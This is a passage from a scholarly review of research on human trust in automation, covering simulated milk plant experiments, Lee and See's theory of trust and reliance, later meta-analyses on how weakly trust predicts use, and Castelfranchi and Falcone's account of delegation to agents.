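Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This part of the theory has held up best, though operators had little reason to consider fiduciary duty when working with a simulated pump. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

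A small fault with unpredictable results also damaged operators' trust more than a large constant error. This makes sense because an operator whose pump always runs ten units slow can ask for ten more, but she can only watch a pump that is sometimes two units fast and sometimes three units slow. Lee and See conclude from these experiments that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. They point to a similar result for trust between people, who give more weight to bad dealings with each other than to good ones.

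Muir and Moray wanted to know how far distrust would spread, since an operator who distrusts a whole plant because of one bad part will waste time overriding good decisions. According to Kelly and colleagues, a faulty display on a pump lowered trust in that pump's controls, even though the controls worked properly. Distrust did not spread to similar but separate systems. This selectivity is reassuring, but it would be a mistake with two copies of the same control software, which have the same faults.

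Muir had predicted that operators' trust would depend first on predictability and last on faith, but the results showed the opposite order. Operators' ratings of faith best predicted their overall trust early on, followed later by dependability and finally by predictability. Lee and See attribute this to the written description that told operators what the automation was for. New operators could rely on that description before they had any record of the pump's performance.

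That surprising result may not be real. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability predicted trust best throughout. It was also generally the best predictor in her driving simulator and in a second milk plant study with engineering students, although faith did better there once participants understood how all the parts worked. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) still called for more replications in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* Lee suspects that people have changed, since her students used the automatic pump more than Muir and Moray's operators had. Another possibility is that ratings of faith, dependability and predictability overlap a lot, so with a dozen people, chance partly determines which one best predicts trust.

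John Lee, co-author of Lee and See, ran more milk plant experiments with Moray, tracking trust from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the first experiment, from 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

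Trust fell after a fault and took several trials to recover. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust then rose while the pump was still faulty, but it did not fully recover. In general, failures lower trust more than successes raise it.

### Self-confidence and inertia

An operator who trusts the controller only moderately may still let it run the pump if she thinks she would do worse herself. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) therefore asked operators to rate both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Those with high self-confidence and low trust tended to run the plant by hand, and those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controllers.

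Kelly and colleagues report that apparent faults in the system reduce an operator's trust, whereas her own accidents reduce her self-confidence. The effect of self-confidence also appeared outside the milk plant. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed equally well.

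The dissertation includes a time-series model that uses an operator's trust, self-confidence and individual bias towards manual or automatic control to predict how much she will use a controller on each trial. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. These figures are high for psychology, but they should be discounted somewhat. People tend to leave a switch where it is, so a model that draws on earlier trials would predict fairly well even if trust had no effect. The bias term also accounts for differences between operators that trust and self-confidence don't explain. The model is more credible because it worked again in a third experiment with different faults, and because the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

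According to Lee and See, the time-series analysis implies that trust has inertia. It moves towards the level that the machine's performance warrants, quickly at first and then more slowly. If *C* is the controller's capability, *T* is trust on the same scale from 0 to 1, and *n* counts trials, the simplest equation with this property is

d*T*/d*n* = (*C* − *T*)/*τ*.

The time constant *τ* sets the speed. Suppose the controller at the plant has been succeeding 90% of the time and the operator's trust in it is 0.9. A worn part then cuts its capability to 0.5. With a time constant of 10 trials, her trust after *n* trials is

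*T*(*n*) = 0.5 + 0.4*e*^(−*n*/10).

Her trust is about 0.86 after one trial, 0.65 after 10 and 0.55 after 20. She closes nearly a tenth of the remaining gap on each trial, and in the meantime she overtrusts the controller even though she is learning.

The harm from this delay depends on the operator's self-confidence. If she correctly thinks that she would succeed 70% of the time by hand, she should take the pump back at once. But her trust does not fall to 0.7 until about the seventh trial, so until then she leaves the pump to a controller that is worse than she is. Once she takes over, she stops seeing what the controller can do, and her trust stays near 0.7. If an engineer replaces the worn part that night, she can find out only by trying the controller again. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in the milk plant.

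The equation is too simple in at least one respect, because it makes trust rise as fast as it falls, while the experiments suggest that trust falls faster. A shorter time constant when trust is falling would correct this. Kelly and colleagues read Lee's model as showing that only the last one or two experiences affect trust. That reading is compatible with a slow exponential curve if the operator's current trust already reflects everything that happened earlier, so that her next rating depends only on her current trust and the latest trial.

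### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two failures that had drawn engineers to the subject. They called overreliance on automation "misuse", as on the *Royal Majesty*, and the rejection of automation that would help "disuse", as in the paper mills. They also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so the fault for either may lie with designers or managers rather than the operator.

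Whether relying on a controller counts as misuse depends on the operator as well as the machine. Suppose the controller holds the tank level properly in 80 batches out of 100. An expert who could manage 90 by hand loses ten batches by leaving the pump on automatic, while a trainee who could manage 60 loses twenty by running it herself. An observer who saw both of them using the controller could not tell whether either was making a mistake without knowing how well each could run the pump by hand.

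Parasuraman and Riley listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on how people use automation, and warned that interactions among such factors, and large differences between individuals, make use hard to predict. Workload strongly affected monitoring in experiments that Lee and See summarise. People who only had to watch an automated system detected almost all of its failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who also had other tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation. Repeating the experiment with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, gave the same result. One remedy was to hand the monitoring back to people for ten minutes, after which they detected substantially more of the automation's later failures.

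Many researchers called this pattern complacency. The word suggests a lazy or gullible person, but the evidence for such a type is poor. In one experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

Moray made a more basic objection, which Kelly and colleagues set out. An operator with several jobs has to divide her attention, and it is rational to look less often at a machine that hardly ever fails. If the best she can do is check the controller every ten minutes, she has a one in two chance of missing a five-minute fault that starts at a random moment. Missed faults therefore do not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should check and show that she checks less often. Moray concluded that complex systems need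 good alarms, because even operators trained to monitor as well as possible will miss some faults.

In the last of John Lee's four experiments, operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. An operator who trusts a controller too much is therefore less likely to see evidence that her trust is misplaced.

### The same controller presented as a person

All these experiments borrowed their idea of trust from human relationships, but none compared a machine with a person doing the same job. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) made that comparison with another pasteurisation plant. In one condition, participants could delegate the pump to an automatic controller. In the other, they could delegate it to someone they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump. Any difference between the conditions therefore had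 to come from what participants believed about their partner.

In both conditions, trust dropped quickly when the trustee's performance declined, and participants delegated more when they trusted more. But the link between trust and delegation was weaker when they thought their partner was human. The second experiment identified part of the reason. Participants who thought their partner would see them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump. This belief had no such effect on delegation to the machine.

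Lewandowsky and his co-authors suggest that operators see themselves as responsible for whatever an automatic controller does, but regard responsibility as shared when they work with a person. This is plausible. An operator who thinks her colleague considers her careless risks her reputation as well as the batch if she keeps control of the pump, whereas a controller forms no opinion of her. Muir's formula omits this concern because it includes only what the trustor expects of the trustee.

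The supposed colleague did only what a controller would do, so he never asked a question, explained a mistake or returned a favour. The experiment shows that believing one has a human partner is enough to change how people delegate, but it probably understates how much difference a real colleague would make.

Trust also fell faster than in the earlier milk plant studies, where it declined slowly. Lewandowsky and his co-authors thought an abrupt loss of trust reasonable in an industrial plant, and possibly essential in an emergency such as an autopilot fault. Differences in the faults may explain the discrepancy, but it means that no one should apply a time constant from one system to another without measuring it again.

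### Aids that people expect to be perfect

Mary Dzindolet and her co-workers studied automated aids that give advice but leave the decision to a person. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the finding that people both overuse and underuse such aids. The team ran experiments with university students on combat identification, or telling friend from enemy. The results depended on how much the students had seen of the aid.

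According to Abbass and colleagues' summary of the results, students with no experience of an aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, which led to misuse when the aid was worse than their own judgement. Once they had worked with it, they trusted it less and tended towards disuse, even when it performed better than they did. Lee and See link this change to an initial expectation that automation will be perfect. For example, someone who expected no mistakes will think poorly of an aid that makes ten in a hundred, and may not notice that she makes twenty herself.

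If that explanation is right, showing people both error rates should help. When students received continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own, disuse disappeared, even though they did not see the aid's individual decisions. This suggests that distrust of a good aid can come from a faulty comparison rather than a dislike of machines. However, there is some evidence that people are harsher on machines than on other people. In work the group published in 2002, people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid.

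The group also found that students did better when they knew under what conditions the aid was likely to make errors. There is a similar case among working air traffic controllers. Since the mid-1990s, several European centres have used a system that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Controllers came to rely on it despite its known reliability problems and many nuisance alerts about situations they had already dealt with. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to the controllers' understanding of the system's limits and their clear view of its benefits, and note that the British reports on the system do not contain the word "trust".

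## Lee and See's theory of trust and reliance, 2004, and later tests

By the early 2000s, researchers had studied trust in automatic pumps, car navigation aids and displays that help people identify targets, and many of their findings seemed to conflict. Lee and See set out to reconcile them. They thought the findings seemed to conflict partly because researchers used the word "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and acts.

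Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, as long as it acts on the individual's behalf. Because the definition ties trust to a goal, it applies to a plant operator's attitude toward a pump controller only when something she wants depends on the controller.

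### Trust as an attitude and reliance as an act

Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to put the four meanings in order. In this framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The operator believes that the controller held the level in nine of the last ten batches. She feels comfortable leaving the pump to it, which is her attitude. She intends to switch it to automatic once she has filled in the log, and then she presses the switch. Her comfort is trust, and pressing the switch is reliance.

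Her workload, her self-confidence, the risk she perceives and the effort of setting up the controller also shape her intention to use it. Lack of time or a wrong setting can then stop her from acting on that intention. If the controller takes 30 seconds to set up and the tank will overflow in 20, she works the pump by hand even though she trusts the controller completely. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour would record distrust, and the plant's engineers might respond by making the controller more accurate when she needed one that was quicker to set up.

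Lee and See's theory gives little indication of how strongly trust and reliance should be linked. They write that trust guides reliance without completely determining it, which is consistent with almost any positive correlation between the two.

### Performance, process and purpose

Earlier work contained many lists of grounds for trusting a machine. Lee and See reduced these to three grounds, which Lee and Moray had first proposed in 1992, and matched them to the three qualities in the model of Mayer and colleagues.

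| Ground of trust | What the operator learns | Matching quality in a person | Example at the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the controller does | Ability | It held the level in 90 of the last 100 batches |
| Process | How it works | Integrity | It speeds the pump up in proportion to the shortfall in the tank |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | Benevolence | They meant it for thin liquids |

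Performance corresponds closely to ability, but process corresponds only loosely to integrity, and purpose to benevolence. Integrity concerns a person's principles, whereas a good process is one whose algorithm suits the situation, which doesn't make the algorithm honest. Purpose resembles benevolence only in that the designers meant the machine to help someone.

The three grounds are useful because people can reason from one to another. An operator who knows that the designers had thin liquids in mind can guess that the controller will do badly with syrup before it spoils a batch. According to Lee and See, trust is fragile if it rests on only one ground but can be quite stable if it rests on several. If the operator knows only the controller's record, she can't tell after an overflow what will happen next. If she also knows how it works, she may be able to trace the overflow to a stuck float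 and keep trusting the controller with the other tanks.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between the grounds for trust. Lee and Moray had participants in their simulated milk plant rate their trust on three scales, one for each ground. Changes in the plant's performance accounted for more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, and the presence of a fault influenced the process ratings most.

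### How people take in the evidence

Lee and See describe three ways people use this information to form trust. One is analytic: a person works out the probabilities and the stakes, as in Deutsch's account of trust. Lee and See doubt people do this often, because even experts seldom compare all their options consciously.

The analogical route, in which a person judges the trustee by its category, by a rule or by what others report, takes less effort. People trust an engineer they have never met because they know engineers are trained and regulated. Hearsay can even offset direct experience. People generally respond more slowly to a warning system once it has given false alarms, but in an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, hearsay that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowdown.

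Lee and See give most weight to the affective route, which is based on feeling. They cite gambling experiments by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their co-workers, in which patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but chose badly. Healthy players showed a bodily stress response before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. The experiments are good evidence that emotion helps people handle risk, but only indirect evidence about automation, because no participant was deciding whether to trust a machine.

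In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of a website depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. None of these features makes a system more capable, so a designer can easily raise trust without giving people a better reason for it. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better if operators can understand it well enough to know when to use it.

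### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is appropriate when it fits what the machine can do. Lee and See describe this fit in several ways, including calibration, which is the match between a person's level of trust and the machine's capability. A person overtrusts the machine when her trust exceeds its capability, and she may then misuse it. If her trust falls short, she distrusts the machine and may not use it when it would help.

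Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Trust can be perfectly calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Suppose the controller's capability rises evenly from 0.50 with the thickest liquid to 0.95 with the thinnest, while the operator's trust rises only from 0.70 to 0.75. Her average trust equals the controller's average capability, 0.725. But her trust changes by only a ninth as much as the capability does, so she overtrusts the controller by 0.20 with the thickest liquid and distrusts it by 0.20 with the thinnest.

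The number of batches she loses this way depends on how well she can run the pump by hand. If she succeeds 65% of the time by hand, and knows it, her trust in the controller is always higher than that, so she always uses it. With the thickest liquid, she then loses 15 more batches in every 100 than she would by hand. If she succeeds 80% of the time by hand, she never uses the controller, and with the thinnest liquid she loses 15 more in every 100 than the controller would.

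Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. Suppose the controller fills the tank correctly 96% of the time but drains it correctly only 60% of the time. An operator whose trust has low functional specificity expects the whole device to be right 78% of the time, the average of the two. If she would manage 70% by hand at either job, she leaves both to the controller, and ten more drainings in every hundred fail than if she had done them herself. The milk plant operators' trust was more specific, since their distrust of one faulty pump did not spread to separate systems.

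Temporal specificity is high when trust follows capability from moment to moment. Trust that adjusts slowly after a fault, as it did in the milk plant, has low temporal specificity. An operator can adjust her trust sooner if she knows what affects the machine. If cold mornings thicken the liquid, she can lower her trust when she sees frost on the window, without waiting for an overflow. Lee and See cite a study in which air traffic controllers trusted their decision aids more appropriately after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation.

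Lee and See treat high specificity as a good thing, but a person can react too quickly. A controller with a steady capability of 0.90 will fail in one batch out of ten. If the operator's trust falls sharply after each failure and recovers after each success, it is changing with chance outcomes while the controller's capability stays the same.

An operator can trust a controller as much as its capability warrants and still easily make the mistake of using it only in proportion to that capability. Suppose the controller succeeds with 80% of batches, the operator succeeds with 60%, and neither can tell in advance which batches will go wrong. Using the controller for 80% of the batches and handling the rest herself saves 76 in every 100 on average, while using it for all of them saves 80.

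### How use and trust feed each other

People learn about a machine mainly by using it, and trust leads them to use it. What they learn then changes their trust. Lee and See argue that this loop can turn a tiny difference in trust between two people into a very large one.

Suppose the operators on the day shift and the night shift would each succeed 70% of the time by hand, and know it. The controller would succeed 90% of the time. The day operator starts with trust of 0.71, so she switches it on. The night operator starts with 0.69, so she doesn't. If the day operator's trust closes about a tenth of the remaining gap with each batch, as in the equation for the milk plant, her trust after *n* batches is

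*T*(*n*) = 0.9 − 0.19*e*^(−*n*/10).

Her trust is 0.83 after 10 batches and 0.87 after 20. The night operator gets no new evidence, so her trust stays at 0.69. The difference between them has grown from 0.02 to 0.18, and the night operator now runs the pump entirely by hand while the other runs it entirely on automatic. Anyone who met them at this point would probably attribute the difference to personality.

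The loop corrects some errors better than others. If the controller were succeeding only half the time, the day operator's trust would fall below 0.70 after one batch and she would take the pump back. The loop can't correct the night operator's error, because she would have to use the controller to discover that it was good. Overtrust can also last if an operator has stopped checking.

How easily people get stuck distrusting a machine depends on the kind of machine. A system that highlights possible targets on a screen shows its suggestions even to people who ignore them. A pump controller shows what it can do only while it is running the pump. To get around this, a plant could display what the controller would be doing while the operator runs the pump by hand.

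First impressions should therefore matter a lot, and Lee and See cite evidence that they do. Fox and Boehm-Davis found that people who started with an unreliable system continued to trust it less and rely on it less after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and fell. Some studies also suggest that trust collapses below a certain level of reliability, but their estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, so designers can't use them to set a safe minimum.

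### Limits on borrowing from trust between people

Lee and See built much of their theory on research about people, and they gave three reasons for caution.

The most basic objection is that automation has no intentions of its own. Loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, and a pump controller has neither. Lee and See reply that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may credit it with motives anyway, especially if it talks. Later evidence on whether seeming human increases trust is mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes several experiments in which making a system more human-like affected trust only under certain conditions or not at all. But in a study of people who already used a virtual assistant, those who saw it as more human-like trusted its integrity more. Human-like features may create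 trust, or people who trust an assistant may come to think of it as more of a person.

The relationship is also one-sided, because colleagues know they are forming opinions of each other, while a machine has no opinion of its operator. As evidence, Lee and See cite the experiment in which Lewandowsky and his co-authors told participants that an automatic controller was a human colleague. They also cite brain scans of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which one region became active after cooperation with either a person or a computer, and another only after cooperation with a person.

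Finally, trust in machines may develop in a different order from trust in people, as when Muir and Moray's operators seemed to begin with faith. Lee and See think trust grows out of whatever information is available first, so they do not regard this as a fundamental difference between people and machines. Members of a temporary team also have to trust each other before they have any history together.

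Machines have since become much more responsive, and Chiou and Lee revised the theory in 2023 to take account of this.

### What raises trust in a machine

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013. They sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, its risks, and the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system.

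A newcomer at the pump who comes from a family of engineers may trust controllers in general. She trusts this one less when the tank holds solvent, and even less after the tank has overflowed twice. The layers can be hard to separate in practice, because the overflows might also change how she feels about automation in general.

Hoff and Bashir also predict when trust and reliance will be less closely linked, which Lee and See's theory does not do. They expect a weaker link when operators cannot judge how much the machine is helping them, and when operators have little freedom to choose.

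*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) estimated the size of these influences, extending *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011). It combined 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies with 63 correlations from 16 studies. Across all factors, the average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations and the average correlation was 0.34. Characteristics of the automation had a correlation of 0.41 with trust, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of the person. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 17% and 3% of the variation in trust.

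That result clearly favors the machine's qualities over the person's, but in the comparisons between groups the two were almost level, at 0.53 standard deviations for the automation and 0.49 for the person. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which kind of study one counts. It is safer to conclude that both matter than that the machine's qualities matter six times as much.

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) did a similar analysis of trust between people in *How and why humans trust*. In the experiments they collected, the trustee's reputation and the closeness between the two parties best predicted whether people saw the trustee as trustworthy. A machine such as a pump controller can have a reputation, but it is hard to see how a person could be close to it, so Lee and See's caution about applying findings about human relationships to machines seems justified here.

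Many AI systems work in ways that their users cannot follow, which makes them a new test of the process ground. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This fits the theory, but it is not a reason for developers to add explanations to everything. If an explanation raises trust in bad advice as much as in good, it makes people's trust less appropriate.

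The order of belief, attitude and intention also has some support. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies in a statistical model. Beliefs about the usefulness and performance of AI affected people's acceptance of it indirectly, through trust and attitudes, which predicted their intention to use it. This fits Lee and See's theory. However, the analysis treats trust and attitudes as separate, while Lee and See define trust as an attitude. It also doesn't test whether people act on their intentions.

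### How closely reliance follows trust

The theory has had most trouble with its last step, from trust to behavior. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's reported trust in a machine and how much they used it or followed its advice. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. A manager who gave the plant's operators a trust questionnaire would learn very little about which of them used the controller most.

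The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from six people in Muir and Moray's milk plant experiment. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.97, which includes everything from a weak negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. The weighted average is a better guide, though the experiments behind it differ a lot in their tasks and in how they measured trust.

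Patton and Wickens (2024) also call the correlation "quite low" in the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They looked separately at experiments that varied the machine's reliability. Greater reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust rose twice as fast as dependence.

A low correlation between trust and use across people is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because people also differ in self-confidence. Suppose an expert rates her trust in the controller at 0.80 and her confidence in herself at 0.90, while a trainee rates his at 0.60 and 0.40. The trainee uses the controller and the expert does not, even though she trusts it more. If an upgrade then raises her trust to 0.95, she starts using it. Her trust and use have risen together, even though a comparison of the two people before the upgrade would have shown less use by the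 person with more trust.

Patton's own experiments support this explanation. In both a simulated warehouse and a task that involved detecting hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Lee's earlier models of the milk plant, which followed each operator from trial to trial, also predicted use much better than a correlation of 0.15 would suggest, though they had the advantage of including the operator's earlier behavior.

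Trust is somewhat better at predicting where people look. In the studies that Patton found, people who trusted a machine more tended to spend less time watching it, with an average correlation of −0.31. This average leaves out a study in which participants had to click for more information, and including it weakens the correlation to −0.14. Glancing at a screen takes almost no effort, so people may do it when they have small doubts that wouldn't lead them to switch the machine off.

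Experiments with AI advice have found slightly stronger links between trust and reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Those who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct advice, but also more of its incorrect advice. This would be expected if trust makes people more likely to follow AI advice in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

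*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between trust and agreement with an AI's advice. But it also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups, which saw different explanations or none, including −0.35 in two of them. If these figures use the same measures, the overall correlation can be positive only because the groups with more trust on average also agreed with the AI more. It would then reflect differences between the explanations and wouldn't show whether trusting people follow advice, so the 0.425 should be given little weight.

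In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve an expert's position, then decided again after a conversation with an AI. Depending on the version of the AI, between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly (standardised coefficient 0.209). The participants' initial position was a much stronger predictor (0.479).

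Some findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but the two groups did not differ in trust at any stage.

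Lee and See propose that beliefs about a machine affect the decision to rely on it through trust, so it is odd that reliance should change while trust does not. People may respond directly to what they have just seen the aid do, and consult their general feelings about it only when they fill in a questionnaire. Or the questionnaire may have been too crude to detect a change in trust. The result is also hard to reconcile with Patton and Wickens's finding that trust responds to reliability faster than dependence does. Tasks probably differ in how easily people can see whether the machine is right, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the disagreement.

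People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI, complaining of made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more. The researchers attributed this to social barriers that make people harder to approach. Similarly, an operator may ask a chatbot about a sticking valve at three in the morning because she doesn't want to wake the engineer, even though she trusts him more. Lee and See's theory can accommodate this, since it lists the effort of engaging a trustee among the influences on the intention to rely. But if effort matters this much, a survey of trust is a poor way to predict what students will use.

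Overall, the evidence supports Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as an act better than it supports the importance of trust. Their theory explains how one person's use of a machine changes over time much better than it predicts which people will use it.

### Whether capability is a single number

Calibration compares trust with capability, which seems to assume that capability is one number and that somebody knows it. Wisniewski and colleagues object that a machine offers a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability and value to the user. They describe a driver whose outdated navigation system suggests a detour. The detour may get him to work early or late, depending on how many other drivers take it, while staying on the motorway will most likely get him there slightly early.

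The same problem arises with pump controllers. Suppose two controllers each succeed in 90 batches out of 100. When the first fails, it spills a little liquid, which costs $10 to clean up. When the second fails, it floods the floor, which costs $1,000. Both have a capability of 0.90, but over 100 batches the first costs the plant $100 and the second $10,000. An operator whose trust in both was exactly 0.90 would count as perfectly calibrated, but that trust would give the operator no reason to prefer either.

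Wisniewski and colleagues add that people can judge a machine accurately and still make a bad decision about whether to use it. A driver may judge a navigation system correctly but wrongly follow it because he underrates his own ability to find the way. They therefore propose calling trust appropriate when people use the machine in the situations where they should, regardless of what they think of it.

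Lee and See have a partial answer. Their definition ties trust to the trustor's goals, so capability should include keeping the floor dry as well as the tank level, since she wants both. A researcher can score how good or bad each outcome is for her and reduce the range to a single expected value. The theory's concepts of resolution and specificity also allow capability to vary with the liquid, the mode and the weather. Wisniewski and colleagues themselves accept that a summary figure such as accuracy can be good enough in practice. Their point about the driver's view of his own ability also fits the 2004 theory, in which self-confidence affects reliance separately from trust.

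The harder problem is knowing the machine's reliability. A researcher can set it in a laboratory, but someone has to estimate it in a working plant, and 90 successes in 100 batches leave a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With that margin, nobody could tell whether an operator whose trust stood at 0.93 was overtrusting the controller. If the supplier updates the software every month, the plant may never run enough batches on one version to find out.

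Researchers also have to measure trust on the same scale as capability. A rating of seven out of ten does not mean that the operator expects seven successes in ten batches. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game to address this. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and they can hand over any share of the work at any moment. The game first measures the speed at which each player can sort 80% of the pieces alone, so that differences in skill do not distort the comparison. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and players rate their trust in the robot and in themselves. Goroza and colleagues published the design without results, so it is still unclear whether players' trust ratings mean the same thing as the robot's percentages.

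## Delegation and the definition of trusted autonomy, 1998 to 2018

Operators in the milk plant only had to decide whether to switch a pump to automatic, because its controller did one job in one way. In the 1990s, computer scientists began building software agents, programs that pursue a goal for a user and choose some of the steps themselves. Users of these agents also had to decide how much of a task to hand over and how much freedom to allow. *Principles of Trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) developed a theory of trust for such decisions. The theory covers people as well as multi-agent systems (MAS), in which several agents deal with each other. It starts with simple reliance on objects and tools and works up to trust that depends on morality and reputation.

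### The beliefs behind delegation

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation". When the plant operator delegates the pump to her colleague, the colleague's action becomes a step in her plan. Trust is the state of mind that leads her to delegate. It consists of a goal, here an unspoiled batch, and seven beliefs.

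| Belief | What the operator believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | Her colleague can hold the level |
| Disposition | He will actually do it |
| Dependence | She needs him to do it, or is better off if he does |
| Fulfilment | The batch will turn out well, thanks to him |
| Willingness | He has decided to do it |
| Persistence | He won't change his mind halfway through |
| Self-confidence | He knows that he can do it |

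The first four beliefs also make sense when the trustee is an automatic controller, but the last three are about a trustee's mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone require only the trustor to have goals and beliefs.

They then calculate a degree of trust from the strength of these beliefs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation,

*T* = *O* × *A* × *D*,

where *O* is the operator's confidence that circumstances will allow her colleague to succeed, *A* is her confidence in his ability, and *D* is her confidence that he will do the job. For a person, *D* is itself the product of willingness and persistence. Unlike in Muir's formula, a zero anywhere reduces trust to zero, which is closer to the view of Mayer and colleagues.

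Suppose the operator can choose between two colleagues and circumstances are perfect. She rates the first at 0.9 for ability and 0.8 for doing the job, and the second at 0.8 and 0.9. Her trust in each is the product of the two ratings, 0.72. A training course that raises ability to 0.95 would raise her trust in the second colleague to 0.86, but her trust in the first to only 0.76, because his main weakness is that he may not do the job. If she knew only that her trust in each was 0.72, she couldn't tell which of them to send on the course.

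Castelfranchi and Falcone's main argument against treating trust as a probability is that people need something to base the estimate on. They concede that if trust were only a probability, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right that the word "trust" adds nothing to an account of commercial risk. But they describe an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will assault her.

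The source of a risk, as well as its size, can affect the decision to delegate. An excellent colleague working with a sticking valve and a careless one working on an easy tank may have the same chance of success, but the operator might hand the pump to only one of them. Bohnet's experiments, in which people minded betrayal more than bad luck, support this. The remedies also differ, because the operator can repair the valve but has to talk to the careless colleague.

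The multiplication is less convincing because it assumes that the beliefs are independent, and the list suggests that they aren't. A colleague who doubts his own ability is more likely to give up, so ability and persistence tend to go together. When they do, multiplying them understates the chance of success.

Even so, researchers still use the theory. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) presents a formal logic with separate symbols for trust in an agent's competence and trust in its disposition. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) bases a pilot study of language models on the theory.

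### Kinds of delegation

*Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) ties an agent's autonomy to the kind and level of delegation it receives. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish weak, mild and strong delegation.

In weak delegation, the operator builds her plan around something her colleague would do anyway. If he always glances at the tank on his way to lunch, she can skip her own noon check without telling him. In mild delegation, she gets him to act without asking him, perhaps by turning the alarm panel to face his desk. In strong delegation, she asks and he agrees. Weak delegation requires her only to predict him correctly, but in strong delegation he has also made a commitment, so she has grounds for complaint if he doesn't check the tank.

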